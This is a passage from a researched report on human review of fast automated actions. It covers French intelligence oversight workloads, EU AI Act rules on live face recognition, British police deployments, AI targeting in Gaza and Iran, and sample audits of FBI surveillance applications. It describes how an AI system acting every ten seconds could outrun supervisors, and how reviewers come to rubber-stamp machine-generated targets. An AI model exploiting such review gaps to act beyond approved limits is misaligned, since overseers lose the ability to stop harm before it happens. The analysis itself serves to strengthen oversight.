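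In 2024 the commission gave 14,316 opinions on phone interceptions and 5,715 on collecting data from computers, according to the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), parliament's joint intelligence committee. Those two techniques alone come to about 80 requests per working day, more than four times the Dutch board's total. If the four judges shared them equally, each would handle 20 a day and have at most about 22 minutes per request, and less once the commission's other work is included. Requests for computer data collection were up 136% from 2,418 in 2020.

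The legal deadline keeps requests from piling up, but an overloaded commission could meet it by reading less, or let the deadline pass. In one of its annual reports, the CNCTR links a fall in unfavourable opinions to better dialogue with the services. The fall could mean that requests improved or, as with any falling refusal rate, that the reviewer became more lenient.

### If an AI system acted within seconds

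The three Dutch and French arrangements would fail in different ways if reviewers fell behind.

| | Dutch board (TIB) | French commission (CNCTR) | Dutch supervisor (CTIVD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it reviews | Before the operation | Before the operation | During and after |
| Time allowed or taken | Usually up to a week | 24 or 72 hours | No fixed time |
| Power to block | Yes | Through the Council of State | Can end it and have data destroyed |
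| If reviewers fall behind | The operation waits | The opinion counts as given | The operation continues unchecked |

Suppose an AI system hacking into a hostile network takes one step every ten seconds. It could take 8,640 steps in the 24 hours allowed for a French opinion. If it had to stop and wait for an opinion on each step, it would lose its speed. The reviewer can approve the target, methods and limits in advance, but not each step.

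A supervisor who reads the log the next morning, 16 hours later, would find that the system had already taken 5,760 steps. The power to stop the operation is still useful if the harm grows slowly, as when a service copies messages for weeks, or if the service can delete what it took. Stopping the operation cannot undo a crash it caused in a hospital's computers. Deletion becomes less reliable when software passes data to other systems within seconds, which makes the warning about late urgent requests more serious.

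The five-day wait for sharing data abroad suggests a compromise. An AI system could take reversible steps at once but would have to pause for a person's approval before an irreversible one, such as damaging a computer or sending data to another state. This works if such pauses are rare and someone can tell in advance which steps are irreversible, which is difficult in a network that nobody has fully mapped. The system's software would also have to enforce the approved limits, for example by halting when it reached a computer outside the permitted network, because no person could intervene in time. The supervisor could check the logs afterwards to see whether the limits had held.

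French law already divides one kind of automated surveillance in this way. The services may run software over connection data to detect possible threats after the commission has given an opinion on the program and its settings. If the program flags someone, the service needs a second authorisation, again after an opinion, to learn who the person is. The software can scan at any speed, but a person still reviews each case before the service identifies anyone. Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many people the program flags. If it flagged 10,000 a day, each of the four judges would have about 11 seconds per person.

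A fast opinion is therefore the better safeguard when the state can wait a day, and a supervisor is useful when the state cannot wait but can undo the harm. Neither could control an irreversible act that takes seconds, unless a person had set the limits beforehand and the software stayed within them.

The Dutch have little experience supervising such software. In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory inquiry into how both services use AI and automated data analysis, to estimate the risks to citizens' rights and decide whether to investigate further. The temporary law also put automated analysis of data from bulk interception under the CTIVD's binding supervision. As of December 2025 the services had not used their power to do this analysis, because they disagreed with both oversight bodies about what the 2017 law allowed.

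## The EU AI Act: court approval for live face recognition

The Dutch and French bodies approve operations whether or not software plays a part, while the European Union's AI Act requires approval when police want to use a particular kind of AI system. Article 5 covers what the Act calls real-time remote biometric identification, which mostly means live face recognition. Software compares faces filmed in a street or station with photographs of people on a watchlist, and alerts an officer if two faces are similar enough. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats this differently from searches of recordings, such as old security camera footage.

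### When police may use it

The Act bans police from using live identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, lists them:

- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
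- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence on the Act's list, if its maximum sentence is at least four years

Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for.

The exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing them, and that law can cover all three purposes or only some. The state must send its rules to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting them. Without such a law, no judge can authorise an exception to the ban. O'Keefe's plan for the United States would require only one vote for each system, but in the EU someone must also approve each use.

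### What the approver decides

Police who want to use live face recognition need approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority, whose decision binds them. *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for an "express and specific authorisation". The police must give reasons for their request. They must also have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database, although in urgent cases they can register it afterwards.

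The approver needs objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate for the stated purpose. The hours, area and people sought must be limited to what is strictly necessary. The approver must also weigh the harm that could occur without the system against the effects on everyone concerned, which would include passers-by. This is a broader review than a British judicial commissioner carries out.

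In urgent cases, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The recital limits this to situations in which it was impossible to get approval beforehand. If the approver refuses, the police must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

The 24-hour limit applies only to the police's request for approval. Unlike the British rule for urgent warrants, Article 5 sets no deadline for the answer, though national law can. The police could use a camera van for one afternoon and have it back at the station before their request was due, and deleting a match does not undo a stop or an arrest.

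Police must also report each use to two national authorities, one for data protection and one for the safety of AI products. According to Recital 36 of the Act, these authorities send the Commission a yearly report. Article 5 requires the reports to include the number of approval decisions and their results, and the Commission must publish annual reports based on them. Article 5 does not specify whether the results must distinguish requests a judge approved in full from those the judge narrowed. This matters because the US surveillance court narrows far more requests than it refuses.

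### Searches of recorded footage

Article 26 has a weaker approval rule for searching recordings. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the text from before this year's amendments. Under that text, police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval from a judge or an administrative authority. The article does not say that the authority must be independent, though a court must be able to review its decisions. Police can also search first and request approval within 48 hours, even if the case is not urgent.

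Police need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time, provided the search is based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception could cover much ordinary police work, such as identifying a burglar in a doorbell video.

A British case shows how such a search can go wrong. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after software linked him to film of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that police held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest, but acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed to it. EU law does not apply in Britain, but the same search in an EU country would probably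 have fallen under the exception and gone ahead without a judge's review.

### Two people for each match

Under the Act, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The rule does not apply to police or border authorities if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

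A second officer's check helps much only if the two officers make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepted one false match in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one false match in a hundred. But the software selects pairs of faces because they look alike, so the pairs that fool the first officer may well fool the second.

The amendments to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They left the Article 5 approval rule in place but delayed the rules on recordings and two-person checks (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

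| | Live identification (Article 5) | Search of recordings (Article 26) | Checking a match (Article 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Judge or independent authority | Judge or administrative authority | Two trained people, possibly both police |
| When | Before use, or on a request within 24 hours if urgent | Before the search, or on a request within 48 hours | Before anyone acts on the match |
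| Main exception | Urgency | First identification of a suspect | Police and border uses, if the law finds the rule disproportionate |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

For the last two columns, public authorities with older systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. A police force that starts using search software in 2027 could therefore run it for more than two years before the approval rule applies to it.

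### Live face recognition in Britain

British police don't need approval from a judge or outside authority to deploy live face recognition. Each force largely decides for itself how and when to use AI tools, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), so its own officers approve deployments.

London's Metropolitan Police is the heaviest user. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that its watchlist has about 17,000 people, mostly from custody photographs. The force scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and counted 10 false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) covers the force's six-month trial of cameras mounted on street furniture in Croydon, south London.

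| Police force and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 3,100 |
| Metropolitan Police, Croydon trial | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, 20 deployments in the past year | 406,001 | 26 | 15,600 |
| Suffolk, three operations in August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | 20,600 |

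Some of the arrests in the figures had nothing to do with the software. Suffolk made two of its four arrests during a deployment that produced no alerts.

Alerts are rare enough for officers to check every one. At Manchester's two-day Caribbean Carnival in August 2026, live facial recognition gave 34 alerts and police made 11 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026). Greater Manchester Police says the system has misidentified one person in more than a million scans. In Southampton, four operations scanned 61,394 faces and produced 20 confirmed alerts and nine arrests.

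These error figures come from the police. They count only the mistakes that officers noticed, and they leave out wanted people whom the cameras missed. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Metropolitan Police's work on face recognition, says that no false alert has led to an arrest. But in February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

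### What a judge could check

Hampshire's deployments scanned an average of about 20,300 faces each. With a watchlist as long as London's, the software would make about 345 million comparisons per deployment, and a single decision under a rule like Article 5 would cover all of them.

Before a deployment, a judge could examine its purpose, place and hours, and ask how often the system had been wrong. The judge could also question the rules for putting people on the watchlist, but could not check every name, because 17,000 names at ten seconds each would take about 47 hours.

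The judge would not see the comparisons, the alerts or officers' decisions to stop people. Article 5 also does not mention the similarity score at which the system raises an alert, although lowering this threshold produces more false alerts. As with the US court's Section 702 certifications, the approval covers the rules and leaves each selection to the agency. Thompson's case shows the weakness of this arrangement, because the software would still have confused the brothers even if a judge had approved a sound deployment that day.

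Approving each alert would not take many judges, since even the carnival produced only 17 a day. But a judge would have to decide quickly, because the person on camera may be out of sight within a minute. A second officer in the control van can check a match in that time, whereas a judge would have to be on standby for alerts.

Approving each deployment takes little time. At half an hour per request, Hampshire's 20 deployments would take a judge ten hours a year. If all 43 forces in England and Wales deployed ten times as often as Hampshire, their 8,600 requests a year would occupy four or five full-time reviewers. The workload would not grow if the police put more cameras at each site or software scanned a hundred times as many faces.

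For the same reason, the limits in each approval matter. One approval for the whole Croydon trial would have covered 23 times as many faces as an average Hampshire deployment. A judge can prevent such broad approvals by authorising only a few hours at a time, as long as there are few enough requests for the judge to read them all.

Judges would have far more work if they had to approve every search of recorded images. British police make more than 25,000 of these searches a month, or at least 300,000 a year, which is almost as many as the communications data requests that IPCO's officials decide. If each search took half an hour to review, the work would need 150 full-time reviewers. The EU's exception for first identifications presumably avoids much of this work, but it also removes the protection that approval would give.

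Even a quick outside review could stop some deployments that police now approve themselves. At the Manchester carnival, some alerts were for registered sex offenders whose conditions police wanted to check, and others were for people allegedly known to carry knives. Neither group fits easily into the EU's three purposes. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live face recognition at a protest for the first time. It placed cameras on the approaches to an anti-immigration march in London and said it had intelligence about a possible threat to public safety from someone attending. The police assessed that threat themselves, but Article 5 would have required a judge to decide whether it was specific, substantial and imminent.

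### The planned British law

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court over its policy. The High Court dismissed their challenge on 21 April 2026, finding that the revised policy, which the force wrote itself, placed sufficient legal limits on the technology.

The Home Office has called the existing legal framework a "patchwork", as Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026) reports. It said the framework neither gave police the confidence to use the technology on a much larger scale nor consistently gave the public confidence that they would use it responsibly. In May, three months after the Home Office's consultation closed, the government was working on a new framework, according to Reuters. The Home Office had said new laws would let all forces use the technology "with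 greater confidence and more often".

For now, outside scrutiny mostly happens after deployments. In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published audits of five forces with 107 recommendations. It found better compliance for live face recognition than for searches of recordings. Greater Manchester Police, for example, had no policy for using the national police database in such searches. Essex Police had paused live deployments in March over accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident that deployments could resume.

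Other forces have expanded their use of live face recognition in the meantime. British Transport Police began a six-month trial at London Bridge station the day before the consultation closed. Suffolk planned deployments in three towns for early November, and the Metropolitan Police intends to put cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

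## Military targeting: human approval of machine-generated targets

Software already proposes military targets faster than people used to find them. Officers in the chain of command approve these targets, and no judge or commission has to agree before a strike. The same army finds the target, approves the attack and carries it out, and an officer who rejects targets answers to commanders who may want more of them.

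International humanitarian law does give those officers a test to apply. The target must be military, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Outsiders usually have to wait until after the attack to ask whether the officers applied the test properly.

### The Lavender investigation

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, is the best-known account of such approvals. It draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 and had used AI to generate targets. They described a program called Lavender, which marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

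According to the officers, the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to check why the program had picked a person or look at the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was a man. *Lavender Unveiled* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also quotes this officer, who handled dozens of targets a day and felt of no use "apart from being a stamp of approval".

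The officers also said they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to an armed group, and some had none. The 10% comes from an internal assessment that the officers described, and GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that no independent body has audited it. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. Checking that the target was male would catch the women among them, but not the men wrongly linked to Hamas. If the officers' account is right, approval was a formality for nearly everyone on the list.

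Abraham's article gives the 20 seconds as one officer's practice in the early part of the war, though +972 Magazine has elsewhere attributed it to several officers. The magazine also shared the accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so a second newsroom reported the story, but both relied on the same six people.

A lack of staff probably cannot fully explain such short checks. Checking 37,000 names takes 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Working ten-hour days, 53 officers could have completed the half-hour checks in five weeks. Half an hour may be too little to examine the raw intelligence on a person, and eight hours per name would have needed about 850 officers on the same schedule. Trained analysts are scarce in a war, but an army that wanted half-hour checks could probably have found 53.

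### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that the military uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

A longer description, which the IDF (2024) published in June of that year and last updated in October 2026, sets out three steps:

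- An intelligence analyst identifies the target after examining the evidence independently. A name in Lavender is not enough, and neither is a suggestion from Habsora ("the Gospel"), a second tool that points analysts to buildings and other objects.
- An authorised intelligence officer approves the target.
- An operational commander decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for that particular strike.

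Abraham's account and the IDF's contradict each other on whether a name in Lavender was enough to approve a target, and they differ on how officers weighed civilian deaths. According to GreatReporter's summary, two of Abraham's sources said early rules allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior fighter. The IDF says its procedures do not permit approving strikes by category.

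The accounts of review time do not directly conflict, because the IDF describes what its rules require but gives no figures for how long the steps take or how many proposals officers reject. Three approvals can still be quick if each person relies on the one before. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing review times and rejections from its own systems, with names removed.

Earlier official statements were less cautious about the role of AI. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said in December 2023 that it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time, and claimed that the Gospel helped reduce civilian casualties.

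### How much faster targets came

The usual figure for the speed-up comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military. He said that people had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 in a day during the May 2021 operation. Sustained for a year, that daily rate would produce 730 times as many targets.

The comparison is questionable. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reports that by 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. If the 2014 total was in the thousands, as this implies, 50 a year cannot have been the army's whole output, since even 5,000 targets would have taken a century at that rate. Kochavi probably meant a particular kind of target or the work of one unit.

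Strikes rose far less than 730-fold. The 2023 figures work out to about 430 targets struck a day, compared with fewer than 150 in the 2014 war, so the daily rate roughly tripled. GreatReporter notes that Kochavi was counting targets produced, not attacks. Aircraft, bombs and the need for approval limit how many proposed targets are struck.

### The American campaign in Iran

The United States has used AI-supported targeting on a similar scale since it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and the software company Palantir develops. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets.

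Most figures for the pace of the campaign come from officials. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) cites defence officials who said they used Maven to identify and bomb over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Infobae's *EEUU confirma el uso de herramientas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reports the twelve-day total given by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, cites a Central Command fact sheet for the first 38 days. Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026) gives the first-day total.

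| Period | Targets struck by the end | Average per day in the period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | Manson |
| Days 2 to 4 | Over 2,000 | About 330 | Terrill |
| Days 5 to 12 | Over 5,500 | About 440 | Infobae |
| Days 13 to 38 | Over 13,000 | About 290 | The Washington Institute |

Planners had presumably chosen many of the first day's targets long before the war, so officers may not have reviewed 1,000 in a day. The later figures better indicate how many targets the military can find and approve while fighting.

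AI's contribution is less certain. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites the Washington Post for the claim that AI helped make the first day's 1,000 strikes possible. Central Command confirmed that it used AI tools but declined to name them, and Manson's sources on Maven and Anthropic's Claude models were anonymous. Manson, who has also written a book about Maven, said in May that the system could handle about 1,000 targets a day before developers added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Even the lower figure is about three times the number of targets the military struck on an average day.

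Vestnik Kavkaza's *US hits over 5,500 targets in Iran* quotes Cooper's statement of the official policy: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper added that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that the tools generate "points of interest" for analysts and that commanders choose targets through a rigorous legal process. Palantir also says that people designate and approve every target, according to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026). None of these assurances includes a minimum review time, and neither does IPCO's pledge to keep a human in the loop.

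GZERO Media reports that an army artillery targeter whom Manson interviewed was sceptical of Maven at first but came to trust it. Eventually he was clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This looks like automation bias, though it is one man's experience and his clicks may not have been the final approval for a strike.

### How many officers approval would need

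There appears to be no official count of the officers who approve targets in either war. The table shows how many officers one approval step would require if each did nothing else for a 12-hour shift.

| Targets a day | 20 seconds each | 3 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 (US average over 38 days) | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 1 | 5 | 42 |
| 5,000 (Maven's reported capacity) | 3 | 21 | 209 |

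The middle column is the median time that Utah judges spent reviewing a search warrant. A three-step process, like the one the IDF describes, would need three times as many people if each step took the same time. Even 209 officers is a small number for the US military, but they would have to know the region, the intelligence sources and the law, and be on duty when the targets came in.

More people can now use the software. Under an agreement of 1 October 2026, every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, can have access to Maven. According to Terrill, about 5,500 Marines used it in one month that summer. Many use it for routine reports, but some will use it to propose targets. The announcement covered access and training, not extra officers to approve those targets.

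### Why commanders shorten approval

When people found targets by hand, finding a target took far longer than approving it, so an extra half hour of checking added little to the total time. Once software finds targets in seconds, that half hour becomes most of the time between a lead and a strike. Targets wait in a queue, and some move while they wait. A commander looking for the cause of the delay will trace it to the people who do the checking.

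In a book published in English in 2021 under a pen name, an Israeli brigadier general proposed a machine that could generate thousands of targets during a war. He wanted to remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving them. Abraham identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit.

Political leaders can add to the pressure. Ben Daniel recounts a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting held about 48 hours into the Gaza war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

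Ben Daniel, whose essay accuses Israel of genocide, argues that AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply. But a prime minister willing to bomb without approved targets might have got his way without any software, by ordering the army to relax its standards. The Gaza figures cannot separate the effect of AI from that of political pressure, because the demand for strikes and the supply of machine-generated targets rose together.

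He also argues that the law of war judges attacks one at a time, so each officer weighs one strike and nobody has to approve the total. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. When each approval covers so small a part, even careful officers could approve thousands of strikes whose combined harm none of them would have accepted. Section 702 has the opposite weakness, since its judges never see the individual choices.

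In an army, the commander who needs the targets can also set the approvers' workload, change the rules on what they must read and choose who does the job. An independent approving body would have the same backlog of targets to review, but it would not report to someone who wants them processed quickly.

### Whether faster analysis can leave more time for checking

Both militaries argue the opposite. Hawkins said that AI does the first screening of incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification, and the IDF says something similar about its own tools. Software that gathers every recent image of a building in seconds might show the officer a playground that a tired analyst would have missed. Some gains in speed also don't weaken human approval. According to the Washington Institute, the head of US Air Force special operations said that AI had cut the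 time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

The argument is sound if the number of targets stays about the same. In a hypothetical team of 20 analysts, each works ten hours a day and spends four hours assembling the file on a target and one hour checking it. The team finishes 40 targets a day. Software then cuts the assembly time to six minutes per target.

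| Targets a day | Time to check each one |
|---|---|
| 40, as before | 4.9 hours |
| 182 | 1 hour, as before |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes |

The same software can therefore give almost five times as much checking time per target or a tenth as much, depending on how many targets the commander asks for. The number of targets can rise to 182 a day, more than four times the old number, without the checks getting shorter. A rule that set a fixed checking time per target or capped the number of targets would keep this benefit, but it would also mean letting some real targets go. Commanders will resist that if the targets are missile launchers about to fire.

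In a long campaign, good targets may run out. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that by July Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A commander in that position can slow down, which gives analysts time to check, or ask the software for weaker candidates. Weaker candidates would need more careful review because more of them would be wrong.

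### Evidence that would show which effect prevailed

The most direct evidence would be the review time per target before and after militaries adopted the software, along with the number of targets and approvers. Militaries could extract this from their systems, as the Utah courts did for warrants, but neither the United States nor Israel appears to have published it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

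The rejection rate would help only alongside an independent estimate of how many proposals were wrong. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and a separate team, with plenty of time, finds that 100 should not have been proposed. Review was working if the approving officers had rejected 90 of those 100, but it was close to a formality if they had rejected ten.

The third and most disputed kind of evidence is the outcomes of strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Civilian harm rose after that, and he found no evidence that the algorithms had reduced it. This counts against claims that AI makes strikes less harmful to civilians, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the rise, since the pace and aims of a campaign also change. The military introduced the algorithms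 in Iraq and Syria in the same month, but the number of strikes they supported there is still classified.

Shabibi also describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven succeeded in finding the vehicle, but the commander had very little time to judge whether its occupants were a threat.

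The deadliest case is the bombing of a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. When Manson reported on it in March, it was unclear who was responsible or whether AI had played a part. Later press reports cited US officials who confirmed American involvement, and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings. If the intelligence was out of date, spending longer on the same file might not have helped the officer, who needed a recent picture of the building.

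Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI could speed up that kind of error if it merely copies the way militaries already work. He sees the greatest risk as nobody checking a decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it. He said militaries rarely ask developers for features that would prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

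## Sample audits: what checking a few cases can and cannot find

Sampling actions saves an auditor most of the work. At half an hour each, a million actions would take 500 reviewers a year if each worked 1,000 hours. Four of them could review a sample of 7,215, the number of matters British judicial commissioners decided in 2024. How much they would find depends on how common bad actions are and who picks the cases.

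### Twenty-nine surveillance applications

In December 2019, the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), reported serious errors in all four applications the FBI had made to the surveillance court to monitor one American during its Russia investigation. The office then began an audit to learn whether those four were unusual.

The auditors tested a rule that the FBI adopted in 2001, after the court complained about errors in 75 applications. For every factual statement in an application, the agent must put a supporting document in a folder called a Woods File. A supervisor checks the folder and signs a form.

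In early 2020 the auditors visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 of the more than 700 applications about Americans that those offices had submitted over five years. The court had approved all 29. The auditors compared each statement with the documents in the folder. They did not search the FBI's other records for support, look for facts that agents had left out, or judge how serious an error was.

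The inspector general reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020). The FBI could not find four of the folders and did not know whether three of those had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained statements that the documents in their folders contradicted or did not clearly support, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst.

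The court then ordered the department to work out how much the errors mattered. FBI field office lawyers rechecked all 29 applications, this time using any record the FBI held. The department's National Security Division, which drafts the applications, decided what counted as an error. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the outcome, which was 209 errors in 27 of the applications:

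| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Statement departs from its source document | 93 |
| Wrong date | 42 |
| Typing error | 38 |
| No support found anywhere | 17 |
| Wrong source of information named | 15 |
| Material | 4 |

A material error is one that could influence the judge's decision on probable cause. In one of the four, the application stated that the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that the target had done so to provoke the police. The department concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined the court's approvals.

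Most statements in the applications were correct. The first 14 applications contained about 2,651 statements, and the department reported errors in 64, or 2.4%. But the division that had written the applications also judged how serious the errors were, and the FBI's field staff were even more lenient. In 30 instances, field staff decided that a problem was not an error, but the division later reported it to the court as one. One office dismissed as "subjective" an omission that the division later classified as material.

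### What 29 cases can show about the rest

The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment, not at random, and roughly kept the FBI's own mix of terrorism and espionage cases. DOJ OIG warned that the results could not be generalized to other applications.

A later count shows why the warning mattered. In March 2020 the FBI's general counsel told every field office to locate the Woods File for each application since January 2015. Out of more than 7,000 files, at least 183, or 2.6%, were missing or incomplete. The audit had found four of 29, or 14%. Applying the audit's rate to all 7,000 would have predicted nearly 1,000 bad files. If the true share were 2.6%, a random sample of 29 would include four or more bad files less than 1% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because 183 is a minimum and the inventory also covered applications about foreigners.

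Three of the 29 applications, or 10%, had a material error. Even if the sample had been random, the usual 95% confidence interval would still be wide, from 2% to 27%, or from about 75 to 930 of the 3,399 applications about Americans in those five years. But the sample was enough to answer the auditors' original question, whether the errors in the four applications from the Russia investigation were a fluke. They cannot have been, because nearly every application checked had errors, at all eight offices.

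### Why the reviewed agency must not choose the sample

The FBI and the National Security Division had been running their own sample audits for years. Lawyers in each field office reviewed one or two current applications every six months, and the division reviewed at least one a year from each of 25 to 30 offices. Horowitz looked at 34 of the resulting reports, which covered 42 applications and listed about 390 problems, none of which counted as material.

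These audits were easier to pass because the field office learned beforehand which application the reviewers would examine, and had time to gather documents that should have been in the folder from the start. The office's own lawyers could also choose the application. Suppose an office has 50 applications and five are seriously wrong. If reviewers pick two at random, they have a 19% chance of including at least one of the five. If the office picks two it knows are sound, the chance is zero, but the report looks the same as one from an office with no bad applications.

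Several reforms followed. The National Security Division stopped giving advance notice. Lawyers at FBI headquarters now use a set matrix to pick the cases for the field offices' reviews. Each field office must record the corrections it makes. Folders are electronic where possible, so reviewers elsewhere can open them. Supervisors must check every statement against the document that supports it.

The division also began a second kind of review, which looks for facts that agents left out of applications. Checking folders cannot find these omissions. In the six months to February 2021, the division reviewed 30 applications for accuracy and 42 for completeness.

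Headquarters is still part of the FBI, so the field office reviews remain internal. An independent auditor would draw cases at random from a complete list, after the agency has acted and without warning it.

### The probability of finding an unlawful act

Suppose a share p of all actions is unlawful. The chance that one randomly chosen action is lawful is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all are is (1 − p)ⁿ. A random sample of n therefore contains at least one unlawful action with probability

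1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs (1 − p)ⁿ to equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3 ÷ p.

| Unlawful share | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Time at half an hour each | Chance with 7,215 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 15 hours | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 hours | Almost 100% |
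| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,500 hours | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15,000 hours | 51% |

In the last row, the hard case, 100 of 1,000,000 actions are unlawful. An auditor who reviews 7,215 actions has about a 51% chance of finding at least one unlawful action and leaves more than 99% of all actions unexamined. The sample contains 0.7 unlawful actions on average. If it contains none, the auditor has learned only that the unlawful share is probably below 3 ÷ 7,215, which still allows for about 415 unlawful actions in the million.

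The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every unlawful action they read. If they miss half, the chance of finding at least one falls from 51% to 30%. FBI field staff failed to recognise 30 real errors, which suggests that the problem is common enough to plan for.

### What small samples do well

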